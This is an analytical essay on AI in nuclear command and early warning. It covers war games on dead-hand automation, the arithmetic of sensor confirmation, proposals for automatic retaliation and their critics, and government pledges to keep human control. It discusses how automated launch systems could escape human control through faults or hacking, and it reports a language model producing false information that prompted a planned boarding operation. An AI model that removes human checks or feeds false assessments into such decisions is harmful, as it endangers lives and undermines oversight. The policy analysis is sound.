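One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". A second planned to cut off the neighbour's command network and announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had automatic authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The announcement may have been a bluff. A third team left the decision with people, but ordered lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on the command network, even if no nuclear weapon had exploded.

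That last order would be especially dangerous against some of the other teams. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of teams that had only the cyberweapon used it against the neighbour's nuclear command, as did 92 per cent of those that were also vulnerable to such a weapon. Many players considered this less escalatory than a conventional strike. If two such states met, a cyberattack that one considered mild could set off nuclear retaliation by the other. An ordinary network failure mistaken for a cyberattack could do the same. The game did not test this, because each team wrote its plan without facing a live opponent.

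Fear of losing command did not lead teams to strike first, although the theory of reciprocal fear might suggest it would. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent of teams did, all of which had the cyberweapon. In each scenario, about half or more of the players whose team was vulnerable and had no cyberweapon said the vulnerability made them more cautious about using nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. The fear was dangerous because of the precautions it prompted, which could make an accidental launch more likely later.

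Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fairly informative, although 9 per cent is at most about ten teams. The game is weaker evidence that real leaders would automate a launch. Players could do so by writing a sentence on a form, while a government would have to build and test the system before the crisis. The two scenarios took only about three hours, so players did not face the long-term risks of keeping an automated arsenal.

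### Speed and signals of restraint

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used a war game to study conventional conflict between forces with autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give these systems and changed the settings during the conflict to show resolve. The systems' speed led to escalation the players had not intended.

RAND also judged that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Deterrence has traditionally depended on people understanding other people. With autonomous systems on both sides, people must also interpret machines, and machines must interpret people and each other. Restraint may be particularly hard for a program to recognise because it often means not acting. If Boria loses a ship and holds its fire, an Ardenian officer may take this as an offer to stop,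 but a program that only counts threats may rate it as a good time to attack.

The judgement about signals was a prediction, and RAND's lessons from play came from a single war game. One game can show that a kind of escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen or whether crews without autonomous systems would have avoided it. RAND recommended playing more scenarios.

Another of its lessons was that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. A state that risks sailors' lives has more to lose than one that sends drones, so its commitment may be easier to believe. This need not contradict the idea that automation makes threats more credible, because the two claims concern different kinds of commitment. Sending a drone may suggest that a state is unwilling to risk much, whereas a system that will launch nuclear weapons by itself suggests that its owner can no longer back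 out.

### A threat that its owner cannot fully control

*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives a fuller account of the British surveys in which Russia threatens to use nuclear weapons over Estonia. One study surveyed members of parliament and two surveyed the public. The clearest result was that an explicit nuclear threat was more credible than an ambiguous one, and made people more willing to give in, whether or not a computer would carry it out. All three studies also found some advantage for automation, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent" because automation did not always make the threat both more credible and more effective.

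Automated threats could also backfire. Compared with ambiguous threats, they made the public more inclined to see Russia as dangerous, to support military spending and to oppose nuclear disarmament. The automated threat was also explicit, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the reaction was due to the computer.

Reducing human control may make a threat more convincing because nobody may be able to stop the launch, but it also makes an accident more likely for the same reason. In the earlier game of Chicken, a commitment to stand firm was worthwhile only if the chance of a collision was below about 1 per cent. Suppose an opponent would defy an ordinary commitment 0.8 per cent of the time, and automation cuts this to 0.3 per cent but adds a 0.9 per cent chance that the machine causes a disaster after the opponent has given way. The threat is more credible, but the total risk rises to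 1.2 per cent and the value of the commitment falls from about 0.2 to −0.2.

The risk of an accidental launch can help make an automated threat effective, as a supporter of such threats could argue, but only if the opponent can reduce that risk by giving way. Schelling compared nuclear brinkmanship to two climbers tied together, one of whom moves towards the edge to frighten the other into agreeing to something. This works because the climber can step back once the other agrees. If faults in Boria's system add five percentage points to the risk whether Arden resists or not, Arden is in more danger but has no extra reason to comply. It may instead try to disable the system, as most teams with the cyberweapon did in the second scenario of the crisis game.

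People could lose control of such a system through hacking as well as by accident. War on the Rocks warns that hackers could try to use an automated launch system to start a war between their enemies.

Whether governments accept these dangers will depend partly on whether officials recognise them. In Schwartz and Horowitz's surveys, members of the public were significantly more likely to expect accidental nuclear use when the threat was automated, but members of parliament were not. The politicians may have been less worried about automation, or the sample of just over 100 may have been too small to detect a moderate difference. They were also potential targets of the Russian system they were judging, so their answers do not show how they would weigh the same risk in their own country's system.

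## Procedures that keep human judgement in the chain

Each safeguard around nuclear weapons catches some errors and misses others. A second sensor can expose a faulty satellite, but it will confirm a real missile launched by mistake. The government that launched it can explain the mistake by telephone, but only if both governments have time to talk. Some of these measures have been in use for decades, while most AI-specific proposals have not been implemented.

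### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The United States uses infrared satellites to detect the heat of rocket engines and radars to detect the missiles later in their flight. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. The two sensors depend on different physical effects, so their errors tend to differ. Sunlight on clouds can resemble a rocket engine in satellite data, but a radar will detect nothing there.

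Suppose each of Arden's two sensors falsely reports an attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both err on the same day one day in a million (0.001 × 0.001). If 10 per cent of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects both sensors, such as a fault in the computer that processes their data, both err on about one day in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.001).

The last column of the table assumes that the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, and that both sensors would detect it.

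| Share of errors with a common cause | Average time between joint false alarms | Chance that a joint report is a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,700 years | 50% |
| 10% | 27 years | 1% |
| All | 2.7 years | 0.1% |

An officer who wrongly believes that the sensors are independent could overestimate the chance of an attack about fiftyfold. Making each sensor more accurate on its own would hardly reduce joint false alarms. They would still occur about every 27 years even if engineers removed nine-tenths of the errors that affect only one sensor.

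A single AI model that interprets both radar and satellite data could be a shared cause of error. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, find Chinese military researchers using machine learning to combine measurements from several sensors into one assessment. This reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and still works if a sensor fails. But an officer who sees only the combined assessment may be unable to tell whether the radar and the satellite each detected a missile. Richter and Tom suggest that a separate algorithm for each type of sensor would be a sign that China had kept the two-sensor check. They rely on published research and cannot say what rules Chinese commanders follow.

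Crews can also mistake a repeated message for confirmation. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a declassified 2011 instruction for American warning crews. Each sensor report travels by a fast line and by a slower one more likely to survive an attack, and software deletes the second copy because one faulty report might otherwise look like two. According to the instruction, designers can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them. Commanders in a war zone, where missiles arrive quickly, accept more false reports in exchange for speed, while the standard for warning of an attack on the United States is much stricter.

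Confirmation has the strongest record of these safeguards. In November 1979 and June 1980, officers identified false alarms by checking the sensors' own data. They could not do this if an AI system showed them only a summary.

Not every nuclear state has had a reliable second source to check warnings against. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) concludes that during the 1995 rocket incident, Russia's satellites could rule out an attack by American land-based missiles, but not one by submarines in the Atlantic or Pacific. Radar had detected something that resembled a submarine missile, so the satellites could not show whether the alarm was false. Washington Monthly's *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (2022) reported that Russia still had no reliable second source. Any country's satellites may miss cruise missiles, which give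 off much less heat than ballistic missiles.

### Who must agree before anyone acts

Conferences held in stages give officers a chance to find an error before it reaches a head of government. *Defensive Watch*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the Cold War routine. When sensors reported a launch, NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites while the Pentagon opened a missile display conference. He then told the other command posts whether the launch threatened North America. Crews followed this routine for foreign launches in general, so they practised it regularly.

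The lowest grade of conference, the display conference, could deal with a mistake without any action outside the command system. In a case that Hartinger reported in 1980, an operator's error during a computer test led a satellite station in Australia to transmit test data as real. The test team recognised the mistake, and the officers held a display conference and took no outside action. Conferences at higher grades could themselves trigger military precautions, as happened in June 1980 when Pacific Command launched its airborne command post. Governments could reduce this danger by letting officers call a conference without automatically raising the readiness of any forces.

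Under the two-person rule, no officer in an American missile crew can launch alone, so one person's panic, malice or mistake is not enough to cause a launch. The rule offers little protection against a false order that looks valid, because both officers receive the same order and have the same reasons to obey it. It also does not apply to the president, who may seek advice but needs nobody's agreement to order a nuclear strike.

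No unauthorised nuclear launch is publicly known, which is consistent with the two-person rule working. But we can't tell from this how many such launches the rule prevented, since locks, codes and training also prevent them. If a program replaced one of the two officers, the rule would still formally apply, but the other officer might only be approving the decision the program had already produced.

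### Forces that can survive while leaders wait

Confirmation takes time, and a government is more likely to allow that time if its weapons would survive an attack. Suppose that launching on a false warning would cost Arden 100, and that waiting through a real attack would cost it *L* more than launching at once. If the probability of a real attack is *p*, launching is better only when

*pL* > 100(1 − *p*).

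Arden should launch once *p* passes 50 per cent if all its missiles are in silos and *L* is 100, but only once *p* passes 98 per cent if most of them are on submarines and *L* is 2. Moving missiles from silos to submarines therefore makes a false alarm less dangerous, even if Arden's sensors do not improve.

*Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) quotes the political scientist Michael Horowitz making this argument about the United States. Horowitz thought the country could "absorb some of these variations in speed" because it would always be able to retaliate. Horowitz (2026) still treats confidence in the ability to retaliate as the main influence on how AI will affect nuclear stability.

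AI could also weaken this safeguard. Shanahan warns that if software could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, their owners would lose confidence that they could retaliate and have more reason to strike first. A state might then automate its own launch in response to better enemy surveillance.

The evidence that survivable forces make leaders more willing to wait is mostly indirect. In 1980, Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines on doubtful warnings because the aircraft were vulnerable on the ground. Leaders with submarines at sea have less need to hurry, but no government has shown that it would use the extra time to wait during a real nuclear attack.

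### Hotlines and advance notice

If Boria launches a missile by accident, Arden's sensors cannot show that nobody ordered it, but Boria's government can tell Arden once it knows. Washington and Moscow have had a direct line since 1963, and the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* includes the first publication of their 1976 agreement on NUCFLASH messages. NUCFLASH is an American military label for an accident or unexplained event that could start a nuclear war.

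Even if the line works, a call may come too late to be a safeguard. In 1962, American officials knew where Maultsby's spy plane was but did not tell their own leaders for over an hour. In 2022, India took two days to publicly explain its accidental missile launch. The listener must also decide whether to believe the caller. A caller reporting an accidental launch would be harder to dismiss if they also shared the missile's expected point of impact or helped the other side destroy the missile.

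Advance notice avoids much of this difficulty because it arrives before anyone is frightened. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. But once launches are normally announced, an unannounced one is more alarming. Suppose Boria tests 20 missiles a year and would attack without notice once in 1,000 years. If it announces none of its tests, about one launch in 20,000 is an attack. If it announces 19 of the 20, about one unannounced launch in 1,000 is an attack. Arden can then worry less about most tests, but if Boria forgets to announce one, Arden should consider that launch about 20 times as likely to be an attack as it would if no tests were announced.

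In 1995, Norway sent notice of its research rocket launch on time, but the Russian radar crew never received it. Governments can easily test whether such notices arrive by sending a practice one and asking the duty crew to report its contents. It is harder to test whether a frightened leader would believe a telephone call. No mistaken nuclear launch is publicly known, so there is no known case of a hotline stopping retaliation for one.

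### Proposals for systems that use AI

One proposal, based on RAND's alternative Ivans, is for a program to interpret the same event using several models of the adversary: one that calculates carefully, one that is careless, and one that has lost control of some of its forces. The officer would see all the results and could look for a response that was tolerable whichever model was right. In Payne's simulations, GPT-5.2 tended to predict milder acts than its opponents took, and Gemini tended to predict harsher ones, so comparing their predictions might at least have exposed the disagreement. However, no published study has tested whether accidents are easier to recognise with several adversary models than with one.

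Models from different companies may still share mistakes because many have learned from similar books and websites. If these portray rival leaders as cold strategists, several models could misread the same accident in the same way. As in the earlier calculation about sensors, a fifth model would help little if it had learned the same error as the other four.

Designers could also require every assessment to include the hypothesis that the act was a mistake. The program would give this hypothesis a probability above zero, because under Bayes' rule no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. It would also list evidence that would make a mistake more or less likely, such as a sudden call from the other capital or unusual activity at the launch site. A simple experiment could show models the same surprising launch with and without the requirement and compare their answers with the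 known rate of accidents. No published study has done this with officers or language models in a nuclear crisis. People might also stop reading a warning that appeared in every report.

A third proposal is for programs to report their uncertainty. If a program gives 100 events a 90 per cent chance of being missile launches, about 90 should turn out to be launches. Engineers can check this because sensors record many real rocket launches and many harmless sources of heat, but they cannot check a 90 per cent estimate that a launch is a deliberate nuclear attack. As Horowitz told Field, countries have not fired nuclear missiles at each other, so a program for recognising such an attack must rely entirely on simulated data. The two percentages may look equally reliable on a screen, so the program should report them separately.

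Leaders also need to know where an assessment came from. Shanahan wants American officials to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear planning. He worries that errors could pass between connected systems until nobody recognises their source. Two reports that drew on the same model's summary could then look like independent confirmation.

### Using AI to gain time

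The most hopeful proposal is to use AI to give people more time. In Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), a speaker explains the argument that algorithms process information faster than people and so could speed up early warning and leave leaders longer to decide. The speaker adds that more people have argued the opposite, partly because algorithms make mistakes. McDonnell and colleagues list longer decision times among the possible benefits of AI in nuclear operations and shorter ones among its risks.

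Whether faster analysis software gives leaders more time to check a warning depends on who uses the minutes it saves. Suppose missiles from one state, Boria, would take 15 minutes to reach another, Arden, and new software cuts Arden's analysis from six minutes to two. Arden's leaders could use the extra four minutes to call Boria or wait for radar data. But their staff could also move the decision deadline four minutes earlier to protect more of Arden's missiles, and the leaders would gain no time. A rule that reserves the saved time for checking would be as important as the software.

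AI could help more in the days before a crisis peaks. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, writes that in 1962 the CIA had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not put the evidence together until January 1963, after American leaders had planned to bomb and invade the island without it. Software that connected the photographs sooner could have warned those leaders that nuclear warheads might be there. People would also have time to check the program's answer, which they may not have with an eight-minute warning. The benefit is plausible, but this case does not show how often a modern program would suggest false connections.

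### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, comprehensive examination of how a state's nuclear systems could lead to accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new review that covers AI. Isabelle Williams argues that older reviews may have assumed that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central. AI puts each assumption in doubt. She also wants reviewers to look beyond launch systems, for example at software for intelligence and targeting.

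Outside reviews have found important faults before. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, GAO checked NORAD's repairs and also criticised a requirement that NORAD use the Pentagon's standard command computers, which GAO considered inadequate for missile warning. A technician looking for a faulty chip might not have questioned that requirement. But reviewers need access, and their findings cover a system only as it was when they examined it. A company may update its model a month later, or an office outside nuclear command may start using a new one.

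Reviewers could feed false warnings into a copy of the system during exercises and record how far each one travels. This would show whether confirmation still works when one AI model processes all the data. Shanahan calls exercises and war games crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture all of nuclear command in a real crisis. No AI-informed fail-safe review has been published, so the Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal cannot yet be judged against an example.

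### What a human in the loop adds

Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College, defends human fallibility in "Salvific User Error", a 2026 article in the journal *Survival*. According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet, he argues that people have repeatedly prevented disaster by departing from instructions when a warning did not make sense. Doubt, fear and caution give leaders reasons to pause and communicate, even though they look like defects in a decision procedure. A machine may follow its rules faster but fail to recognise a situation that its designers did not expect.

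Petrov is Orlando's best example, though Orlando's claim that Soviet leaders would almost certainly have launched goes further than the evidence. The American alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit the argument less well. Officers there mostly prevented escalation by following procedure. They compared displays, consulted the sensors and held a conference, and these steps gave them the information that made their judgement useful.

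Departures from procedure can also cause accidents. The Indian convoy that fired a missile into Pakistan in 2022 had failed to unplug its combat connectors as the rules required. The crew of the Vincennes misread largely accurate data and shot down an airliner. Famous false alarms give a biased picture of disobedience because every doubter in them was right. An officer who doubts a warning should be free to stop it from leading to a launch, but no one should be free to bypass the checks that prevent a launch.

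A person is most useful as a second source of judgement, so the lesson about shared causes applies here too. Suppose Arden's program produces ten false warnings over a long period, and an officer who sees the raw data catches nine. If she sees only the program's summary, she may catch none, even though a human has approved every warning. Experience with automated cockpits suggests that people can even believe they have checked a warning when they have not. Field describes a study of pilots who said they would not trust an automated report of an engine fire without other evidence. In simulations they trusted it anyway, then told the researchers they had seen confirming evidence when there was none.

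Time pressure makes approval even less informative. War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* notes that an American president might have less than ten minutes to absorb a warning, review the options and decide, possibly while moving to safety and without ever having practised. Another War on the Rocks article argues that preventing AI from independently controlling nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risks of unintended launches. That seems right if a leader must accept the software's account of what is happening. The human veto is still useful against an outright malfunction, but governments have published no tests of how often officials reject a convincing false warning with so little time.

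### The case for automatic retaliation

If ten minutes is too little time for a frightened president to judge well, the president could decide on responses beforehand. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin developed this idea in two articles. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), they argued that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons were leaving American leaders too little time to respond. Some hypersonic cruise missiles might arrive within six minutes of launch. An enemy who expected to destroy the American command system before it could order a response might no longer fear retaliation. Under their proposal, AI would detect an attack, choose among responses that the president had already approved, and direct the forces.

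About five years later, the two men described the proposal in more detail. A new president would discuss possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president these choices during an attack. The president could switch on automatic mode in a crisis and announce this to the enemy. The system would then match an attack to the closest planned scenario and authorise the chosen response itself. Several algorithms of different designs would assess the sensor data, and a person would step in if their results differed.

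Manual mode has some appeal even for critics of automation, because a leader who had considered the options calmly might choose better than one hearing them for the first time, and could still refuse to act. Automatic mode removes the chance to refuse. Its safeguard is to bring people in when the algorithms disagree, but if the algorithms shared an error, they would agree and nobody would be brought in. The scenarios that Lowther and McGiffin describe are enemy first strikes. If the list contained no accidental launch, a program that selects the closest match would have to treat an accident as an attack. Designers could add a scenario for accidents in which the response is to wait, but the program would still have to recognise an accident.

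O'Brien replied that Lowther and McGiffin had exaggerated the threat. The Russian Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower on a long flight, giving leaders more time. Cruise missiles near the American coast are a real danger, but they have been one for a long time. He also doubted that a machine would cope better than people once an enemy had deceived some sensors and destroyed others. A warning program in wartime might be unable to distinguish true data from false, unlike a program that plays the board game Go, which always has the correct position of every piece.

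O'Brien preferred mobile command posts, backup communications and letters of instruction aboard submarines. He also suggested restoring mid-air refuelling to the president's aircraft, which could keep a leader alive and in contact for hours longer. These measures make retaliation more certain without requiring an immediate decision. Lowther and McGiffin had considered investing in weapons that could survive a first strike, such as missiles moved by road and rail. They objected that the United States would then have to absorb an attack, with many deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders.

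That objection is serious, but automatic retaliation does not stop missiles already in flight. It saves lives only if the threat of it deters the attack, and the British surveys give mixed evidence about how much automation adds to a nuclear threat. Orlando suggests that attackers would be more cautious if they suspected a machine might retaliate without hesitation, although he opposes letting AI decide whether to launch.

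The danger of automatic mode is easier to calculate for Arden. If a tenth of its sensor errors share a cause, a 30-day crisis in automatic mode carries about a 0.3 per cent chance of a joint false alarm, and nobody would be in place to stop the response. If the errors were independent, the chance would be 0.003 per cent. Both figures assume that sensors and software fail no more often in a crisis than in peacetime. Field tests of the algorithms could improve estimates of ordinary failures, but no government could test automatic mode against the event it is designed for, a nuclear attack by an enemy that is also trying to deceive the system.

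## Government commitments on human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether such a promise would forbid the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed, because a president who had approved each response beforehand and then switched the system on could claim to have made the decision. No government has accepted a duty that another state could enforce. The texts also differ in whether they cover only the order to launch or also the warnings and advice that inform it, which a mistaken model of the opponent would affect.

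### The American, British and French pledges

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out the administration's nuclear policy, the United States pledged that a person would take part in every step "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire recall that McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a public promise after a national commission on AI recommended restrictions in 2021. They say Defense Department officials found the idea odd. The pledge appears in a paragraph about unintended nuclear escalation.

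Read literally, the word "informing" extends the pledge to early warning as well as launch, because an early-warning system's assessment informs the president's decision. But the review did not define which actions are critical or what the person in the loop must be able to see, so an analyst who approves a program's summary without looking at the sensor data might qualify. McGuire reads the restriction narrowly. He calls it "profoundly wrong" to summarise the policy as no AI in nuclear command, and he expects AI to be very useful in early warning and detection. The pledge is also only policy, so a later president can change it without asking Congress.

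Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge in 2022. They promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions on nuclear use. Their wording covers the same actions as the American pledge and leaves the same terms undefined.

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. A president cannot repeal this alone, so it should last longer than a posture review. However, it is a policy statement, not a ban, and it mainly concerns how an order reaches the weapons. The principle would still be met if a president ordered a launch based on a program's badly mistaken assessment and officers carried out the order by hand.

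### The statement by Biden and Xi

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. American officials had spent about two years trying to get China to make such a statement. Vaddi describes it as much simpler than the American pledge and declines to call it an agreement.

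The sentence leaves out "informing", so it does not cover warning or advice. It also does not define its terms or provide a way to check compliance. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, told War on the Rocks that it was a valuable first step. However, Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments held an official dialogue on AI in May 2024, six months before the statement, and then went more than two years without another.

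### The vote at the United Nations

The broadest text is UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). In it the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves, and to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies. The preamble mentions shorter response times, automation bias and invented outputs as possible causes of accidental use. But General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, even when they contain the word "demands", and this one does not define control or oversight.

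The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nuclear-weapon states are the ones that would have to change their behaviour, but according to RSIS, a research school in Singapore, they all voted against it or abstained.

Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States and Russia both voted against the text in the Assembly's disarmament committee that November. The best-documented American objection is to a companion resolution on military AI in general, which the delegation said risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. The same objection may explain the American vote on the nuclear text, but nuclear states also had their own reasons to object to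 that text. It describes the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and asks governments to publish doctrine that they normally keep secret.

The resolution put China, Britain and France in an awkward position because it takes note of their own pledges. China could withhold support without contradicting its 2024 pledge, which promised much less than human control over a whole command system. It is harder to argue the same for Britain and France, whose pledges already cover actions that inform a decision.

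The resolution mentions pledges by four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), but none by Russia. It also mentions none by India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. According to the United Nations, only Russia, Israel, North Korea, the United States and Burundi opposed the companion resolution. India and Pakistan neither opposed it nor abstained. Soviet leaders reportedly rejected a version of Perimeter without a crew in the 1980s, but that decision was secret and gives other states little assurance about Russia's system today.

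Other meetings have added little. The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreed outcome document, even though its chair had cut the draft to the treaty's most basic principles, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). The conference therefore produced no agreed position on AI. At a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a non-binding text that repeated the British and French wording almost exactly. China did not endorse it, and neither China nor the United States signed the declaration at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

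### What the US–China dialogue has produced

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI, and announced more details after meeting in Washington that September. The two governments emphasised different things. The Chinese account affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would next meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

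The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement is broader than the 2024 statement because it goes beyond nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in some ways. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

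China's account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which said that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. This is a proposal about AI in general and does not mention military operations. In a dispute over what the leaders had promised, each government could point to its own account.

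Trump separately announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. The incident channel was still one of Bessent's aims when he spoke before the Shenzhen trip, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work or how anyone would monitor it.

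Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi for a meeting in Shenzhen that could have produced Russia's first shared commitment on human control. The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. According to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), they set out no steps for managing those risks, and the other main points of their statement were about the United Nations, oil and the International Criminal Court. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the statement, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

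### The missing promise about warning and advice

| Commitment | What people must control or take part in | Does it reach warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|
| American pledge, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes, if they count as "critical" |
| British and French pledges, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions | Yes, if they count as "critical" |
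| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Not explicitly |
| US–China statement, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, but without defining control |
| Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent described it | Military decisions made with AI, above all major operations | Not explicitly |

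Even the wider texts set no standard for the software that advises people. In the earlier radar-lock example, Arden's program put the chance of an attack at 5 or 83 per cent, depending on its designers' estimate of how often peaceful pilots made mistakes. None of these commitments covers who makes that estimate or requires anyone to tell a leader what it is. If the program reported 83 per cent and Arden's president ordered an attack without knowing the estimate, a person would still have controlled the decision.

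The planned boarding of a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 raises the same problem. If CNN's account is right, people both ordered and stopped the operation, but the reason for it was false information generated by a language model. An order to go ahead would have met the standard that Bessent described in November, as would the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries.

McGuire's view suggests that the gap is partly deliberate. One argument for it is that a ban on AI in early warning would also exclude software that filters out false tracks. Short of a ban, governments could commit to some of the procedures already proposed for these systems, such as disclosing when a language model contributed to an assessment.

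Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient because states have not agreed on definitions, rules or ways of holding each other to account. According to the Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants China and the United States to define "meaningful human control" together. Otherwise, he warns, they could use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. A shared definition could settle, for instance, whether approving a launch months in advance counts as controlling it.

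Jiang would also forbid AI to attack the other side's nuclear command autonomously, and Sisson would let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on it. These rules would help mainly against a program that exceeded its instructions, which the other side might mistake for a deliberate attack. They would have allowed the attacks in Schneider and colleagues' crisis game, where people made the decisions and most teams with a cyberweapon used it against the neighbour's nuclear command in the more dangerous scenario.

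### Can anyone check a promise about software?

Satellite photographs can show missile silos but not which program interprets a warning, and a government could replace that program as soon as inspectors left. War on the Rocks' article on the dialogue argues that AI is a poor subject for arms control for related reasons: the same technology has many civilian and military uses, cheating is hard to detect, and states do not want to reveal what their systems can do. It adds that states are reluctant to accept limits on a technology whose military value they do not yet know.

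Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts that these obstacles are real but considers some of them "frequently overstated". It argues that an agreement would not become obsolete within months, because armed forces absorb new AI much more slowly than companies release it. It adds that because AI comes largely from private companies, some of the standards and testing methods are already public, and governments could refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes. Its answer to the worry about speed is good, but its answer on cheating is less convincing, because a public testing standard does not show which model an armed force has installed or whether that model passed.

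The more tempting a promise is to break, the more checking it needs. Most leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves, so they have little reason to secretly break a promise to do so. Perry World House observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow a machine that launches on its own, though it does not count their statements so far as formal commitments. A limit on automated warning would be more tempting to break, because a state that cut out human checks could respond minutes sooner. A state that fears a disarming first strike might be tempted to automate the launch as well.

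Kimball recommends that the major nuclear states make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, supported by regular reports on how they use AI in nuclear operations and by independent audits. He also wants technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Reports and talks could begin without access to anyone's source code. For example, Arden could tell Boria that two officers examine the radar and satellite data separately before any warning reaches the president, and Boria could ask what happens if they disagree. Boria could not confirm the answers, but Arden might find it hard to keep false ones consistent over years of meetings. Audits would be more reliable if the auditors had full access, which a government might give to its own legislature's auditors but probably not to a rival's.

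A War on the Rocks article instead favours confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals' behaviour easier to understand. Its examples include a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to prevent dangerous encounters at sea. States can easily abandon such measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement called the Vienna Document. The article argues that a departure from expected behaviour can itself serve as a warning. However, a state that carelessly missed a report could then appear to be preparing for war.

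An incident channel depends least on verification, because its purpose is to explain an event that the other side may already have noticed. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks the channel would likely be used if an AI agent broke into computers in the other country. The two governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, because a low threshold could bury an important message among trivial ones and a high one could leave the other side guessing about what happened.

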